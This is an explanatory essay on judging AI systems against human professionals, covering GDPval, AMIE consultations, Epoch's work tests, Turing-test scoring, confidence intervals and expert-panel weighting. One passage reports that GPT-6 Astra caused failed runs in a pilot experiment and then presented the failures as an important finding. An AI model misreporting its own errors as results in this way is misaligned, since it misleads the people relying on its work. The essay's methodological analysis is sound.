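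OpenAI publicly released 220 of the tasks. A professional takes nearly seven hours on average to do one. To grade a model's attempt, another professional from the same occupation reads the request and the files, then ranks the model's work against the human's without being told which is which. A comparison takes more than an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, which gives nine comparisons per task for each model.

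In the original results, graders rated the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's 47.6 per cent of the time. Scores then rose quickly, and *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) gives 70.9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by December 2025. Such figures are comparable only if they treat ties the same way. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that the public leaderboard reports wins alone and wins plus ties as separate measures.

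"Better" also covers several qualities. Claude was strongest on appearance, including page formatting and slide layout, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy, including correct calculations. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its files for layout and other errors, and had it choose the best of four attempts, graders preferred its work about five percentage points more often. Appearance matters in professional work, but a bank that wants correct spreadsheets would learn more from separate ratings for accuracy and layout, as Colby did from rating PARRY on separate dimensions.

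### What a win rate leaves open

Patwardhan and colleagues also took tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human and had other professionals rate, in absolute terms, how bad the model's work was. Around half of the ratings were "acceptable but subpar", meaning that the work was usable but weaker than the human's. About 29 per cent were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3 per cent in the catastrophic category, which covers mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In the remaining 23 per cent, the new rater thought the model's work was better than the human's.

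GPT-5's win rate was 39 per cent, so it lost at most 61 per cent of its comparisons. If 29 per cent of those losses were unusable, the unusable losses made up at most about 18 per cent of all its work. A model can evidently lose to professionals more often than it wins and still produce usable work most of the time. The exact share of usable work is uncertain because these raters did not assess the work that had won, and some of that may have been unusable too but better than a poor human effort.

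The distinction changes the practical conclusions. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate how long a task takes if a professional lets the model try first, reviews the result and redoes the task when the result is not good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the model's working time, R is the time to review its work, H is the time a person needs to do the task alone, and w is the model's win rate. For GPT-5, M is about 4.5 minutes, R is 109 minutes, H is 404 minutes and w is 0.39. The expected time is about 360 minutes, so the professional works 1.12 times as fast as without the model.

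But a professional who is short of time would not redo a usable report just because a colleague might have written a better one. The formula should therefore use the probability that the work is acceptable, for which the win rate is only a stand-in. If 82 per cent of GPT-5's work is usable, which assumes that everything that won was also acceptable, the expected time falls to about 186 minutes and the professional works more than twice as fast. The same experiment can therefore support a trivial time saving or a large one, depending on whether the work must be better than a colleague's or only acceptable. Both estimates leave out the harm done by catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge of their own estimate.

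The error can also run the other way, with a win rate that makes a system look better than it is. Suppose that judges use one consistent scale of quality. Let w now be the share of cases in which the system's work is at least as good as the comparator's, c the share in which the comparator's work is acceptable, and a the share in which the system's work is acceptable. Work that equals or beats acceptable work must itself be acceptable, and work that loses to unacceptable work must itself be unacceptable. It follows that:

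w + c − 1 ≤ a ≤ w + c

Suppose a system equals or beats professionals in 70 per cent of cases. If the professionals' work is acceptable 90 per cent of the time, the system's must be acceptable at least 60 per cent of the time. If theirs is acceptable only 40 per cent of the time, that minimum falls to 10 per cent. The win rate therefore can't establish a minimum unless we also know how often the professionals' work is acceptable.

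A win rate does not measure how often the human's work is acceptable. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their time estimates ignore the possibility that the human's work is also unsatisfactory. MYCIN's evaluators avoided this problem because their judges rated the humans' prescriptions by the same standard as the program's.

### Better than the doctors, but how good?

Medical schools use objective structured clinical examinations to apply one standard to many candidates. Students see actors trained to portray patients with particular illnesses, and examiners score what the students do. Researchers at Google have used this format to test AMIE, an experimental AI system that interviews patients, suggests diagnoses and recommends next steps.

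In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues had actors consult the AI system AMIE and primary care doctors by text chat, in random order. Specialist physicians rated AMIE better on 28 of 32 measures. However, few doctors normally consult by text, so the format may have put them at a disadvantage.

*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, August 2026) met this objection by moving the consultations to video. The study compared AMIE with ten primary care doctors on 100 scenarios. Fifteen professional actors performed the scenarios, which ranged from heart and lung complaints to psychiatric ones and included some patients who had already recovered. Another 20 primary care doctors reviewed the consultations in random order, scoring each against a 20-point checklist written for that scenario and giving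 more general ratings.

| Measure | AMIE by video | Doctors by video |
|---|---|---|
| All checklist points | 83% | 68% |
| History-taking | 86% | 78% |
| Perception and examination | 74% | 47% |
| Clinical reasoning | 90% | 76% |
| Treatment planning | 79% | 67% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 91% | 77% |

These differences were all statistically significant. AMIE's advantage in diagnosis was smaller, and no longer significant, when the reviewers counted a correct diagnosis anywhere in the first three. The actors preferred AMIE's way of assessing and explaining their condition. They preferred the doctors for building rapport, but that difference was not significant.

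Nagda and colleagues describe this performance as "expert-level", but that is relative to ten doctors who averaged four and a half years' experience after residency. The checklist also gives an absolute score, but 83 per cent does not show whether a consultation was safe. AMIE missed about a sixth of the points, and a missed point could mean omitting a minor courtesy or failing to tell a patient when to seek urgent help. Reviewers recorded consultations in which AMIE gave no advice about warning signs. In another, an actor moved the left knee when the right one needed examining, and AMIE did not notice.

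AMIE's lead over the doctors was largest in perception and examination. AMIE systematically guided patients through physical tests over the video link, while the doctors often relied on asking questions. Nagda and colleagues say more research is needed on whether such tests are clinically necessary and worth the patient's effort. If many are not, part of AMIE's lead reflects a flaw in the checklist, which gives points for tests that don't help the patient much.

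Despite these results, Nagda and colleagues write that the system is not ready for use with real patients, citing its trouble with tremors and subtle emotional cues, among other limitations. The doctors who scored 68 per cent are already licensed to practise, so Google's researchers clearly required more of the system than a higher score.

### Judging models by an employer's standard

An employer deciding whether to hand a task to AI usually cares more whether the work is good enough than whether it beats an average professional's. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed testing AI on tasks that people regularly do at work. The researcher Anson Ho tried this with his own job in February 2026, and the AI failed every task.

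Epoch then extended the idea to other jobs in the organisation. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by October it had given six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the graders used a rubric of what they would expect from an employee. A score of 100 per cent means Epoch would be happy to automate the task. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent, and an employee who submitted work like theirs would have had it rejected or sent back for revision.

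A score of 65 per cent does not mean that a model has done 65 per cent of the job. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A grader could give it credit for running the experiment and writing it up, but the mistake makes the conclusion worthless.

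In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, not even the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark results. The index only compares models with each other, so the top model can still fall short of what Epoch expects from its staff.

In GDPval, a much older model had already reached 70.9 per cent against experienced professionals. Different standards explain part of the gap between that figure and these results, but the tasks differ too. GDPval's requests spell out nearly everything the model needs to know, whereas Epoch's tasks require models to gather context for themselves. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's requests to 42 per cent of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the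 missing context.

Epoch's standard is also unusually strict. Elsewhere, AI has met an absolute standard on at least some paid work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported in July 2026 that agents were finishing 16 per cent of freelance projects to professional quality, up from 2.5 per cent eight months earlier. MYCIN's 90 per cent target is a reason to check whether full marks on Epoch's rubric are a realistic demand. To find out, graders would need to mark employees' ordinary work by the same rubric, without knowing whose it is.

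Another reason to be cautious about the finding that no model passed any task is that Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

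## What counts as passing

Epoch set its pass mark by asking what it would accept from an employee. Researchers who run Turing-style tests often borrow a figure instead, commonly the 30 per cent from Turing's forecast.

### The 30 per cent rule

Turing believed that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator, after asking questions for five minutes, would have at most a "70 per cent chance of making the right identification". The interrogator would therefore be fooled at least 30 per cent of the time.

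In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, was reported to have passed the Turing test. It had convinced 33 per cent of the judges that it was human at an event marking sixty years since Turing's death. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, explain that the organisers had mistaken Turing's prediction for a scoring rule.

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2021) also applied the rule in medicine. *A blind randomized validated convolutional neural network for auto‐segmentation* tests a program that outlines the area to irradiate on scans of patients with rectal cancer. Ten cancer doctors each judged 100 scan slices. Each slice showed one outline by the program and one by an experienced doctor, coloured red and green at random, and the judges chose the better one for treatment. The program would pass if they preferred its outline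 more than 30 per cent of the time. They did so in 405 of 1,000 judgements, and in 452 when they repeated the exercise two weeks later, so Wu and colleagues concluded that the program had passed.

If the two sets of outlines were equally good, the judges should have chosen the program's about half the time, but they preferred the doctors' by nearly three to two. Eight of the ten judges favoured the doctors' outlines in the first round and nine did in the second. Under this rule, a program could lose 69 comparisons out of 100 and still pass. The rule also doesn't fit the question the judges were asked, because Turing's forecast was about mistaking a machine for a person and these judges were choosing the better outline.

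The same study contains much better evidence for the program. The judges also rated single outlines from ten other patients without knowing who had drawn them. In the first round, they rated 94.6 per cent of the program's outlines and 94.0 per cent of the doctors' as usable with minor edits at most. The program took about 15 seconds per patient, compared with 45 to 60 minutes by hand. A hospital could sensibly adopt a program even if judges usually prefer the doctors' outlines, provided that nearly all of the program's outlines are acceptable and it saves most of an hour per patient.

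In *An Adversarial Deep-Learning-Based Model for Cervical Cancer CTV Segmentation*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) used the same 30 per cent mark and attributed it to Turing's original proposal. Their nine judges preferred the program's outlines in 54 per cent of 1,800 judgements, so the program would also have met a 50 per cent mark.

### Fifty per cent or the human score

Fifty per cent is the natural benchmark when a judge has to choose between one person and one program. It is harder to justify when the judge meets only one of them, because the rate at which judges take real people for human may not be 50 per cent.

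Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, ran a test of this kind with 500 participants. Each interrogator talked to one partner for five minutes and then said whether it was a human or an AI. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, ELIZA 22 per cent and real people 67 per cent. GPT-4 passed by the standard of 50 per cent, since its score did not differ significantly from that. But its score was significantly lower than the score for real people, so it failed by the standard closer to Turing's rule, which is a comparison with people. The paper's title is therefore too strong, because the interrogators could tell GPT-4 from people to some extent.

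A program can also score too high to count as indistinguishable. In Jones and Bergen's later experiment with pairs, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time, so they were responding to some real difference and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that a machine's best possible score is therefore 50 per cent. By that standard, LLaMa did better than GPT-4.5, with a score of 56 per cent that did not differ significantly from the human score.

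Researchers seldom use Turing's own benchmark, in which a man pretends to be a woman, because it requires a second experiment. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, describes it as one of several competing ways to score the game. She and Temtsin's team then tried it, with 37 man-woman games, 37 games involving GPT-4-Turbo and no time limit. Interrogators told the man from the woman in 16 games (43 per cent) and identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 (97 per cent), so the program failed by any of these scoring methods. The 43 per cent estimate was too imprecise to show whether the human benchmark differs from 50 per cent.

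### Why "no significant difference" does not prove equality

Many studies count a program as passing if the judges' accuracy does not differ significantly from chance. *Cultural Competence in Context*, the study of a language model in Finland, used this rule. In 36 games, 17 judges identified the human correctly, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, so the model passed.

A confidence interval shows how little 36 games can establish. If a proportion p of n independent judgements are correct, the 95 per cent interval is approximately

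p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If researchers repeated an experiment many times and calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval each time, about 95 per cent of those intervals would contain the true value. For the 33 Finnish judges who made a decision, the interval runs from about 34 to 69 per cent. The result is compatible with judges who are only guessing and with judges who can identify the human two times in three. The interval is nearly as wide for the 41 psychiatrists who tried to pick out PARRY, 21 of whom were right.

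A non-significant result may mean there is no difference, or that the experiment was too small to find one. If Finnish judges could really identify the human 60 per cent of the time, a test with 33 decisions would miss this about four times in five. Under this rule, recruiting fewer judges makes a program more likely to pass, which gives researchers a reason to run small experiments.

Researchers can avoid this by working out beforehand how many judgements they need. Suppose they want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true accuracy of p, using the usual 5 per cent significance level. The number of independent judgements is approximately

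n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

| True accuracy of the judges | Independent judgements needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 20 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |

Halving the difference that the test should detect roughly quadruples the number of judgements.

Jones and Bergen recognised the problem, so they would count GPT-4 as passing only if interrogators in the same experiment identified ELIZA as a machine. But ELIZA is easy to spot, and an experiment large enough to distinguish its score of 22 per cent from chance may still be too small to distinguish a score of 45 per cent from chance.

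### When the same judges and cases recur

These calculations assume that every judgement is independent, which is rarely true. One doctor may be stricter than another or prefer a certain style of outline, so two judgements by the same doctor tend to be alike. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the required number by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of judgements per judge and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same judge. If each judge makes 20 judgements and ρ is 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. The 194 judgements in the table become 379, which takes 19 judges. If each judge makes 100 judgements, the multiplier rises to 5.95 and the test still needs 12 judges. However many cases they each assess, the panel can't have fewer than about ten members.

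If all 1,000 judgements in the rectal-cancer outlining study were independent, the interval around 40.5 per cent would run from 37.5 to 43.5. An interval based on how much the ten judges' individual percentages vary is wider, from about 35 to 46. That whole interval is still below 50 per cent, so the finding that judges preferred the doctors' outlines holds.

The cervical-cancer result depends more on whether the judgements are treated as independent. If they are, the 1,800 judgements give an interval of about 52 to 56 per cent, which suggests that the judges preferred the program. An interval based on the nine judges runs from about 49 to 59 per cent, which includes an even split. Liu and colleagues also found no significant preference in their own test, but they wrote that the program performed "equally well or even better" than doctors.

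Cases can be related too. The 100 slices in the rectal-cancer study came from ten patients. If the program misreads one patient's anatomy, it may lose on all ten of that patient's slices with all ten judges, which turns one mistake into 100 lost judgements. The wider intervals above account for variation between doctors but not between patients, and adding more judges would not change that.

### Choosing an equivalence margin

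To show that a program is about as good as a person, evaluators first have to choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. The program passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference falls inside the margin. A small study has a wide interval, so the program will usually fail, whereas it would usually pass under the "no significant difference" rule. Researchers normally use a 90 per cent interval, which is the same as testing each end of the margin separately at the 5 per cent level.

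*Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* (Streiffer, Press and colleagues, 2026) used this method on a program trained to imitate doctors' decisions about patients aged 65 and over. Ten primary care clinicians each reviewed 80 past consultations. For each, they saw a list of diagnoses and a list of orders, such as blood tests and scans. The lists came at random from one of two versions of the program or from the clinician who had seen the patient, and the reviewers did not know which. They marked every item they disagreed with and added anything they thought was missing. The margin for passing was one disagreement per consultation.

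| Program's general version | Extra disagreements per consultation, compared with clinicians | 90% interval | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 0.31 | 0.09 to 0.53 | Yes |
| Orders | 1.3 | 1.0 to 1.6 | No |

The other version, which Streiffer and colleagues had adjusted to imitate clinicians whom their colleagues rated highly, gave almost the same results.

The interval for diagnoses lies inside the margin but excludes zero. The program's diagnoses were therefore slightly but measurably worse than the clinicians', yet still equivalent to them, because equivalence here means only that the difference is smaller than one disagreement.

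That margin is generous. Reviewers typically had one disagreement with the real clinician's diagnoses, so a program could have nearly twice as many and still pass. With a margin of half a disagreement, the program would have narrowly failed. Streiffer and colleagues say they chose the margin in advance, but they did not register or publish a protocol beforehand, so outsiders can't confirm it. Every disagreement also counts the same, whether the program missed heart failure or listed a trivial complaint.

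A margin should depend on how much harm the extra errors would do, and a narrow margin can take many cases to test. In the invented test of referral letters, the margin was five percentage points, and the AI came about three points behind the doctors, with sixty letters from each. But the 90 per cent interval runs from about 15 points behind to 8 points ahead, so the company has not shown that the AI is within five points of the doctors. If the specialists would accept 85 per cent of both kinds of letter in the long run, the company would need about 630 of each to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the AI is within the margin, before allowing for the same specialists judging several letters.

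### Telling the difference and the habit of answering "human"

A judge's accuracy depends both on how well they can tell human from machine and on how readily they give each answer. The figures in *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* (Burn, Zwick and colleagues, 2026) let us separate the two. The researchers trained a language model to write the notes that a Swiss hospital sends out when a patient goes home. Four outside doctors each read 60 notes, half of them written by the model, and said which ones they thought an AI had written.

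| Notes | Doctors answered "AI" | Doctors answered "human" |
|---|---|---|
| 120 by the model | 42 | 78 |
| 120 by clinicians | 38 | 82 |

The doctors were right 51.7 per cent of the time. They caught 35.0 per cent of the AI notes (the test's sensitivity) and correctly passed 68.3 per cent of the human ones (its specificity). The gap between those figures reflects their tendency to answer "human", which they did about two-thirds of the time for both kinds of note, rather than any greater skill at recognising human writing.

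Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, measures the ability to discriminate separately from this habit. Let H be the share of AI notes that judges call AI, and F the share of human notes that they wrongly call AI. The function z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. The ability to discriminate is then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) = z(0.350) − z(0.317) = 0.09

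A d′ of 0 means judges can't tell the notes apart. A d′ of 1 corresponds to 69 per cent accuracy for a judge with no leaning towards either answer, when half the notes are by AI. A second measure, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], describes any such leaning. Here c is 0.43, and a positive value means the judges were reluctant to answer "AI".

Accuracy alone can hide a judge's ability to tell AI work from human work. A judge with a d′ of 1 who very rarely answers "AI" (a c of 1.5) is right only 57 per cent of the time. Such reluctance does not explain the Swiss result, because d′ is itself close to zero. But even if all 240 judgements were independent, the 95 per cent interval for d′ would run from about −0.24 to 0.42, and the upper end corresponds to 58 per cent accuracy for an unbiased judge. The study also had only four doctors, who hardly agreed on which notes were by AI.

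The doctors' tendency to answer "human" has a much larger effect on the share of AI notes that pass as human work, a figure that a company might advertise. The doctors took 65 per cent of the AI notes for human work, but a panel with the same d′ and an equally strong tendency to answer "AI" would have done so only 32 per cent of the time. According to Proudfoot, Turing anticipated this opposite bias in 1952, when he worried that jurors might call every hidden player a machine to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled.

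The instructions given to judges can bias them towards one answer. In *Multi-Conditioned Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Model (mDDPM) for Medical Image Synthesis* (Krishna, Wang and Mueller, 2024), three radiologists labelled lung scans as real or fake. They were right 45.6 per cent of the time, and the image generator passed. But nobody had told them that half the scans were fake, and they answered "fake" only when they noticed something odd, in about 22 per cent of cases. Most of the scans they called fake were real, which is some evidence that the generated ones had no obvious flaws. Telling judges the proportion in advance would make the result easier to interpret, and showing them one real and one fake scan together would prevent them from answering "real" to both.

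Judges who compare pairs can still rely on a misleading clue. In the Finnish experiment, judges cited colloquial language as a sign of the human in 23 exchanges. They were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6, because the model usually wrote more colloquially than the person did. Judges did better when they looked for signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes. Overall accuracy was therefore near 50 per cent partly because judges held an outdated belief about what AI can write, and the same model might fail once judges learn that it can write colloquially.

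## Who judges, and against whom

The choice of judges and the choice of people whose work the program has to match can each change a result as much as the pass mark can.

### Sixteen radiologists and one vote

*Eyes Tell the Truth* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes GazeVal, a way of testing synthetic medical images that also records where radiologists look. Sixteen radiologists saw 30 real chest X-rays and 30 that a diffusion model had generated from real patients' reports. Another radiologist had already removed images with obvious faults. The sixteen first diagnosed every image without knowing that some were synthetic. About ten days later, they looked at the images again and judged which were real.

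Individually, the radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time, recognising 86 per cent of the real images and 74 per cent of the synthetic ones. When Wong and colleagues counted each radiologist's answer as a vote, the combined answer was right for 58 of the 60 images (96.7 per cent). The radiologists did not discuss the images, so the improvement came entirely from combining their answers.

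Voting helps when judges are usually right and make different mistakes. The table shows how often a majority would be right if all the judges were equally accurate and their errors were independent.

| Number of judges | Each is right 80% of the time | Each is right 60% of the time | Each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 90% | 65% | 35% |
| 7 | 97% | 71% | 29% |
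| 15 | 99.6% | 79% | 21% |

By this calculation, the sixteen radiologists did about as well as seven independent judges would. They probably fell short of 99.6 per cent because many of them misjudged the same images.

The result matters for the many imaging studies that use two or three raters. Two raters who are each right 80 per cent of the time disagree about nearly a third of the images, with no third rater to break the tie. A majority vote among three such raters still gets one image in ten wrong. A small panel may also be unusually weak or strong. The share of synthetic images that each radiologist caught had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, so three similar radiologists could easily average 60 per cent or nearly 90.

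A small panel can still show that experts can spot a program's images, as the two radiologists did with most of the synthetic X-rays of sponges and needles left in patients. If two or three experts fail, a larger group might succeed. A developer claiming that "radiologists cannot tell" therefore needs to report the panel's combined verdict as well as its members' average score.

### Junior and senior judges

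*FreeTumor* (Wu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tested a program that adds artificial tumours to CT scans. Thirteen radiologists from four hospitals in China each judged the same 90 cases, half of them real and half synthetic. The researchers told them the type and location of each tumour or lesion, but not how many cases were synthetic.

| Radiologists | Synthetic cases they caught | Real cases they called synthetic | Overall accuracy |
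|---|---|---|---|
| Six juniors | 41.5% | 28% | 56.6% |
| Seven more senior | 59% | 31% | 64% |
| All thirteen | 51.1% | 29% | 60.8% |

The figures for the seven seniors are derived from the published ones for the juniors and the whole panel. The seniors caught more fakes than the juniors with about as many false alarms, so greater suspicion alone does not explain the difference. On the d′ scale, where 0 means guessing, the seniors scored about 0.75 and the juniors about 0.36. The juniors had five to ten years of clinical experience. A developer could have recruited only juniors, making the synthetic tumours seem more convincing, and still truthfully described the panel as board-certified radiologists.

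Wu, Zhuang and colleagues counted a synthetic tumour as passing if more than half the panel judged it real. Of the 45 tumours, 28 passed, so the majority vote identified only 17 (38 per cent) as synthetic, whereas the average radiologist identified 51 per cent. Voting made detection worse here because the radiologists answered "real" about 60 per cent of the time, and a majority vote amplifies a shared bias as well as shared knowledge. The panel's make-up also mattered, because if all six juniors judged a tumour real, only one senior had to agree for it to pass.

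### What to settle about a panel

Years of experience in a profession are a poor guide to how well someone makes some kinds of judgement. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who argued that expert intuition is reliable where a field has regularities to learn and people get feedback on their judgements. Radiologists often learn from an operation or a later scan whether a diagnosis was right, but in ordinary practice they aren't told when they have mistaken a synthetic X-ray for a real one. Evaluators who ask judges whether a machine produced something therefore need judges who know AI output as well as the subject, and can give them labelled examples to practise on. If the question is whether a referral letter is acceptable, judges mainly need experience of acting on such letters. Goldfarb and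 colleagues also give candidates trial cases, some of them deliberately ambiguous, and assess their reasoning as well as their conclusions.

The judges should not have helped to build the system. In *A TURING Test Scenario to Estimate an AI System's Validity*, Jantke, Knauf and Abel point out that a designer who acts as a judge cannot detect an error that he believes to be true and has put into the program. Independence also depends on who picks the panel. OpenAI recruited the professionals who graded its own models in GDPval, although it hid the source of each piece of work from them. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that AI companies cannot credibly evaluate their own products, just as they cannot credibly audit their own accounts. Their organisation, Forum AI, builds automated evaluation systems, so it has its own interest in that conclusion.

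Jantke and colleagues also recommend choosing experts who hold contrary views. The MYCIN study shows that a result can depend on who judges. In the meningococcal case, the judges split four to four over penicillin alone, which left MYCIN short of a majority. If a colleague with the opposite view had replaced one of the four cautious judges, MYCIN would have passed the case with the same prescription.

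The number of judges needed depends on how precise the result must be and how many schools of thought the field contains. A panel of fewer than about ten can rarely give a narrow estimate, but even ten specialists trained in the same hospital may share a habit that one trained elsewhere would question.

Judges also need enough time. GazeVal's radiologists took about 30 seconds to diagnose an X-ray but only about eight to decide whether it was real. Wong and colleagues warn that 60 images in a session is more than radiologists usually read, and that tiredness may have affected their judgement. Pay also influences who takes part. Most of the psychiatrists to whom Colby's group mailed PARRY transcripts never sent back usable ratings, and they may well have included the busiest practitioners.

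### How the comparator moves the result

In the meningitis study, MYCIN clearly beat the student but not the doctors. A developer could therefore have claimed a clear win over human prescribers after recruiting only students, but at most a tie after recruiting only faculty.

Including a student is still useful for showing whether the judges can recognise weak work, but it is a mistake to treat the student as the standard. In *A Framework for Validation of Rule-Based Systems*, Knauf, Gonzalez and Abel (2002) want a system's answers to be equivalent to those of the best human experts, which is much harder than matching a typical expert. If a program is exactly as good as each of five specialists, then, ignoring ties, it will beat a randomly chosen specialist in half of all cases but all five in only one case in six.

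The conditions under which people work matter as much as their rank. The people compared with MYCIN had no time limit. In GDPval, applicants needed at least four years' experience and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz before they could supply tasks. Reviewers then checked each task five times on average, and its writer revised it in response. The human work used for comparison was therefore probably more polished than what the same professionals would send a client when busy.

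In the invented test of referral letters, the ten family doctors could write their letters between appointments, as they normally do, or with half an hour for each. The program might easily beat the hurried letters but lose to the careful ones. The hurried letters are the right comparison for a hospital that wants to know whether the program would improve the letters it receives, because they are what it gets now. But beating them wouldn't justify advertising that the program writes as well as a doctor, since most readers will imagine a doctor writing carefully.

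### A panel that rates its own answers

MYCIN's evaluators needed one group to prescribe and another to judge. Knauf and colleagues wanted a single panel to both answer the test cases and judge the answers, so that the evaluators could also learn how good the judges were. They designed the method for programs that reason with if-then rules, but the panel procedure works for any system that gives definite answers.

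1. The system and each of the n experts answer every case. An expert may answer "unknown".
2. An organiser removes the names and shuffles the answers. Jantke and colleagues recommend showing all the answers to one case together, in a new order for each case.
3. Every expert rates every answer as correct or incorrect and says whether he or she is sure. Experts may also decline to rate an answer.
4. The organiser estimates each expert's competence on each case and uses it to weight that expert's rating of the system.

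In *Validating Rule-Based Systems*, Knauf, Gonzalez and Jantke (1999) point out that the answers an expert judges include the expert's own. An expert who marks that answer wrong without recognising it has shown some doubt about the case. Knauf et al. estimate each expert's competence case by case because few people are equally good at every part of their field.

Jantke and colleagues give the formulas. Five quantities, each between 0 and 1, go into an expert's competence K on a case:

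- self-estimate: half for giving an answer other than "unknown", and half for the share of the other answers that the expert was willing to rate;
- certainty: the share of the other answers that the expert rated and was sure about;
- consistency: 1 if the expert rated his or her own answer correct, and otherwise 0;
- stability: 1 if the expert was sure about that rating, and otherwise 0;
- others' ratings: among the other experts who were sure, the share who rated this expert's answer correct.

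The competence is then

K = (self-estimate + certainty + consistency + stability)/6 + (others' ratings)/3

Let r be 1 if an expert rates the system's answer correct and 0 if not, and let c be 1 if the expert is sure and 0 if not. The system's validity on the case is a weighted average over the experts:

v = Σ(K × c × r) / Σ(K × c)

The validity of the whole system is the average of v over all the cases, and the system passes if this average reaches the minimum required for its intended use.

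In an invented case, three experts and the system diagnose a patient who has a fever and a severe headache. Experts A and B and the system answer "bacterial meningitis", while expert C answers "tuberculous meningitis". Each expert rates an answer correct only if it matches their own. All three are sure of every rating, except that B is unsure about rejecting C's answer.

| Expert | Self-estimate | Certainty | Consistency | Stability | Others' ratings | Competence K | Rating of the system |
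|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 | Correct |
| B | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.78 | Correct |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | Incorrect |

The system's validity on this case is (0.83 + 0.78) / (0.83 + 0.78 + 0.67), or about 0.71. An unweighted vote would have given 0.67.

The method requires each of n experts to rate n + 1 answers per case, so ten experts and sixty cases would need 6,600 ratings. That is feasible when an answer is a single diagnosis, but hardly so when each comparison takes an hour, as it does in GDPval. Because the same experts write and rate the answers, a system also scores well by giving whatever answer most of them gave. MYCIN's judges, at least, had not written any of the ten prescriptions they rated.

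### The expert who is right alone

Suppose the laboratory later finds tuberculosis. Then C was right, but the formula gave C the lowest competence because two colleagues were wrong. If the minimum validity was 0.7, the weighting also raised a wrong answer above that threshold.

This objection is sound, but the weighting does less harm than it seems to. Others' ratings make up only a third of the competence score, so a confident and consistent expert keeps a weight of at least 0.67 even if every colleague disagrees. In the example, C's share of the total weight fell from 33 to 29 per cent. The wrong answer did well mainly because two of the three experts believed it, and they would have outvoted C under equal weights too.

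Colleagues' opinions are also evidence about who is right. If three experts are each right 80 per cent of the time about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, then when they split two to one, the lone expert is right only one time in five. Trusting the majority is sensible for a single decision when nothing else is known, but across a whole test it gives the wrong verdict in a fifth of the split cases, and in more if the experts in the majority learned the same mistake.

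The formula penalises doubt more than disagreement. If C had suspected tuberculosis but been unsure about rejecting the system's answer, c would have been 0 and C's rating would have dropped out, leaving the system with a perfect score of 1. An overconfident expert gets full marks for certainty and stability on every case, whether right or wrong. The formula does not check experts against the facts, because the method is meant for fields without an answer key. *Towards Validation of Rule-Based Systems* (Knauf, Philippow and colleagues, 2000) assumes that the experts know everything as a team, though not individually. In the example the team did know the answer, since C gave it, but the calculation could not identify it as correct.

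When laboratory results exist, as they did for MYCIN's patients, evaluators can use them to estimate competence instead of relying on colleagues' opinions. Without such results, a split among the judges is more useful as a warning than as a score. An average over sixty cases would hide the disagreement, so the organiser can instead report v for each case, show C's reasons to the other judges or bring in a tuberculosis specialist.

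### Past verdicts and stand-ins for absent experts

Any method that needs this many ratings soon runs short of experts. Knauf, Tsuruta and colleagues (2004) complain in *Improving AI systems' dependability by utilizing historical knowledge* that busy experts have to supply the same knowledge again each time a system changes. They propose reusing the results of past sessions.

*The Power of Experience* (Knauf, Tsuruta and colleagues, 2004) describes a database that stores, for each case, the answer an earlier panel rated best, along with who gave it, who rated it, how sure they were and when. In a new session, the organiser adds an old answer to those being judged if it differs from the system's. The database therefore acts as an extra expert who answers cases but doesn't judge them. The current panel has to rate the old answers without seeing the earlier ratings, partly because knowledge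 changes and partly because the panel has to take responsibility for the verdict.

A software agent can also stand in for a missing expert. If the expert has seen the case before, the agent repeats the expert's latest answer. If not, it copies the answer of the colleague whose past answers most often matched the expert's. It chooses ratings in the same way.

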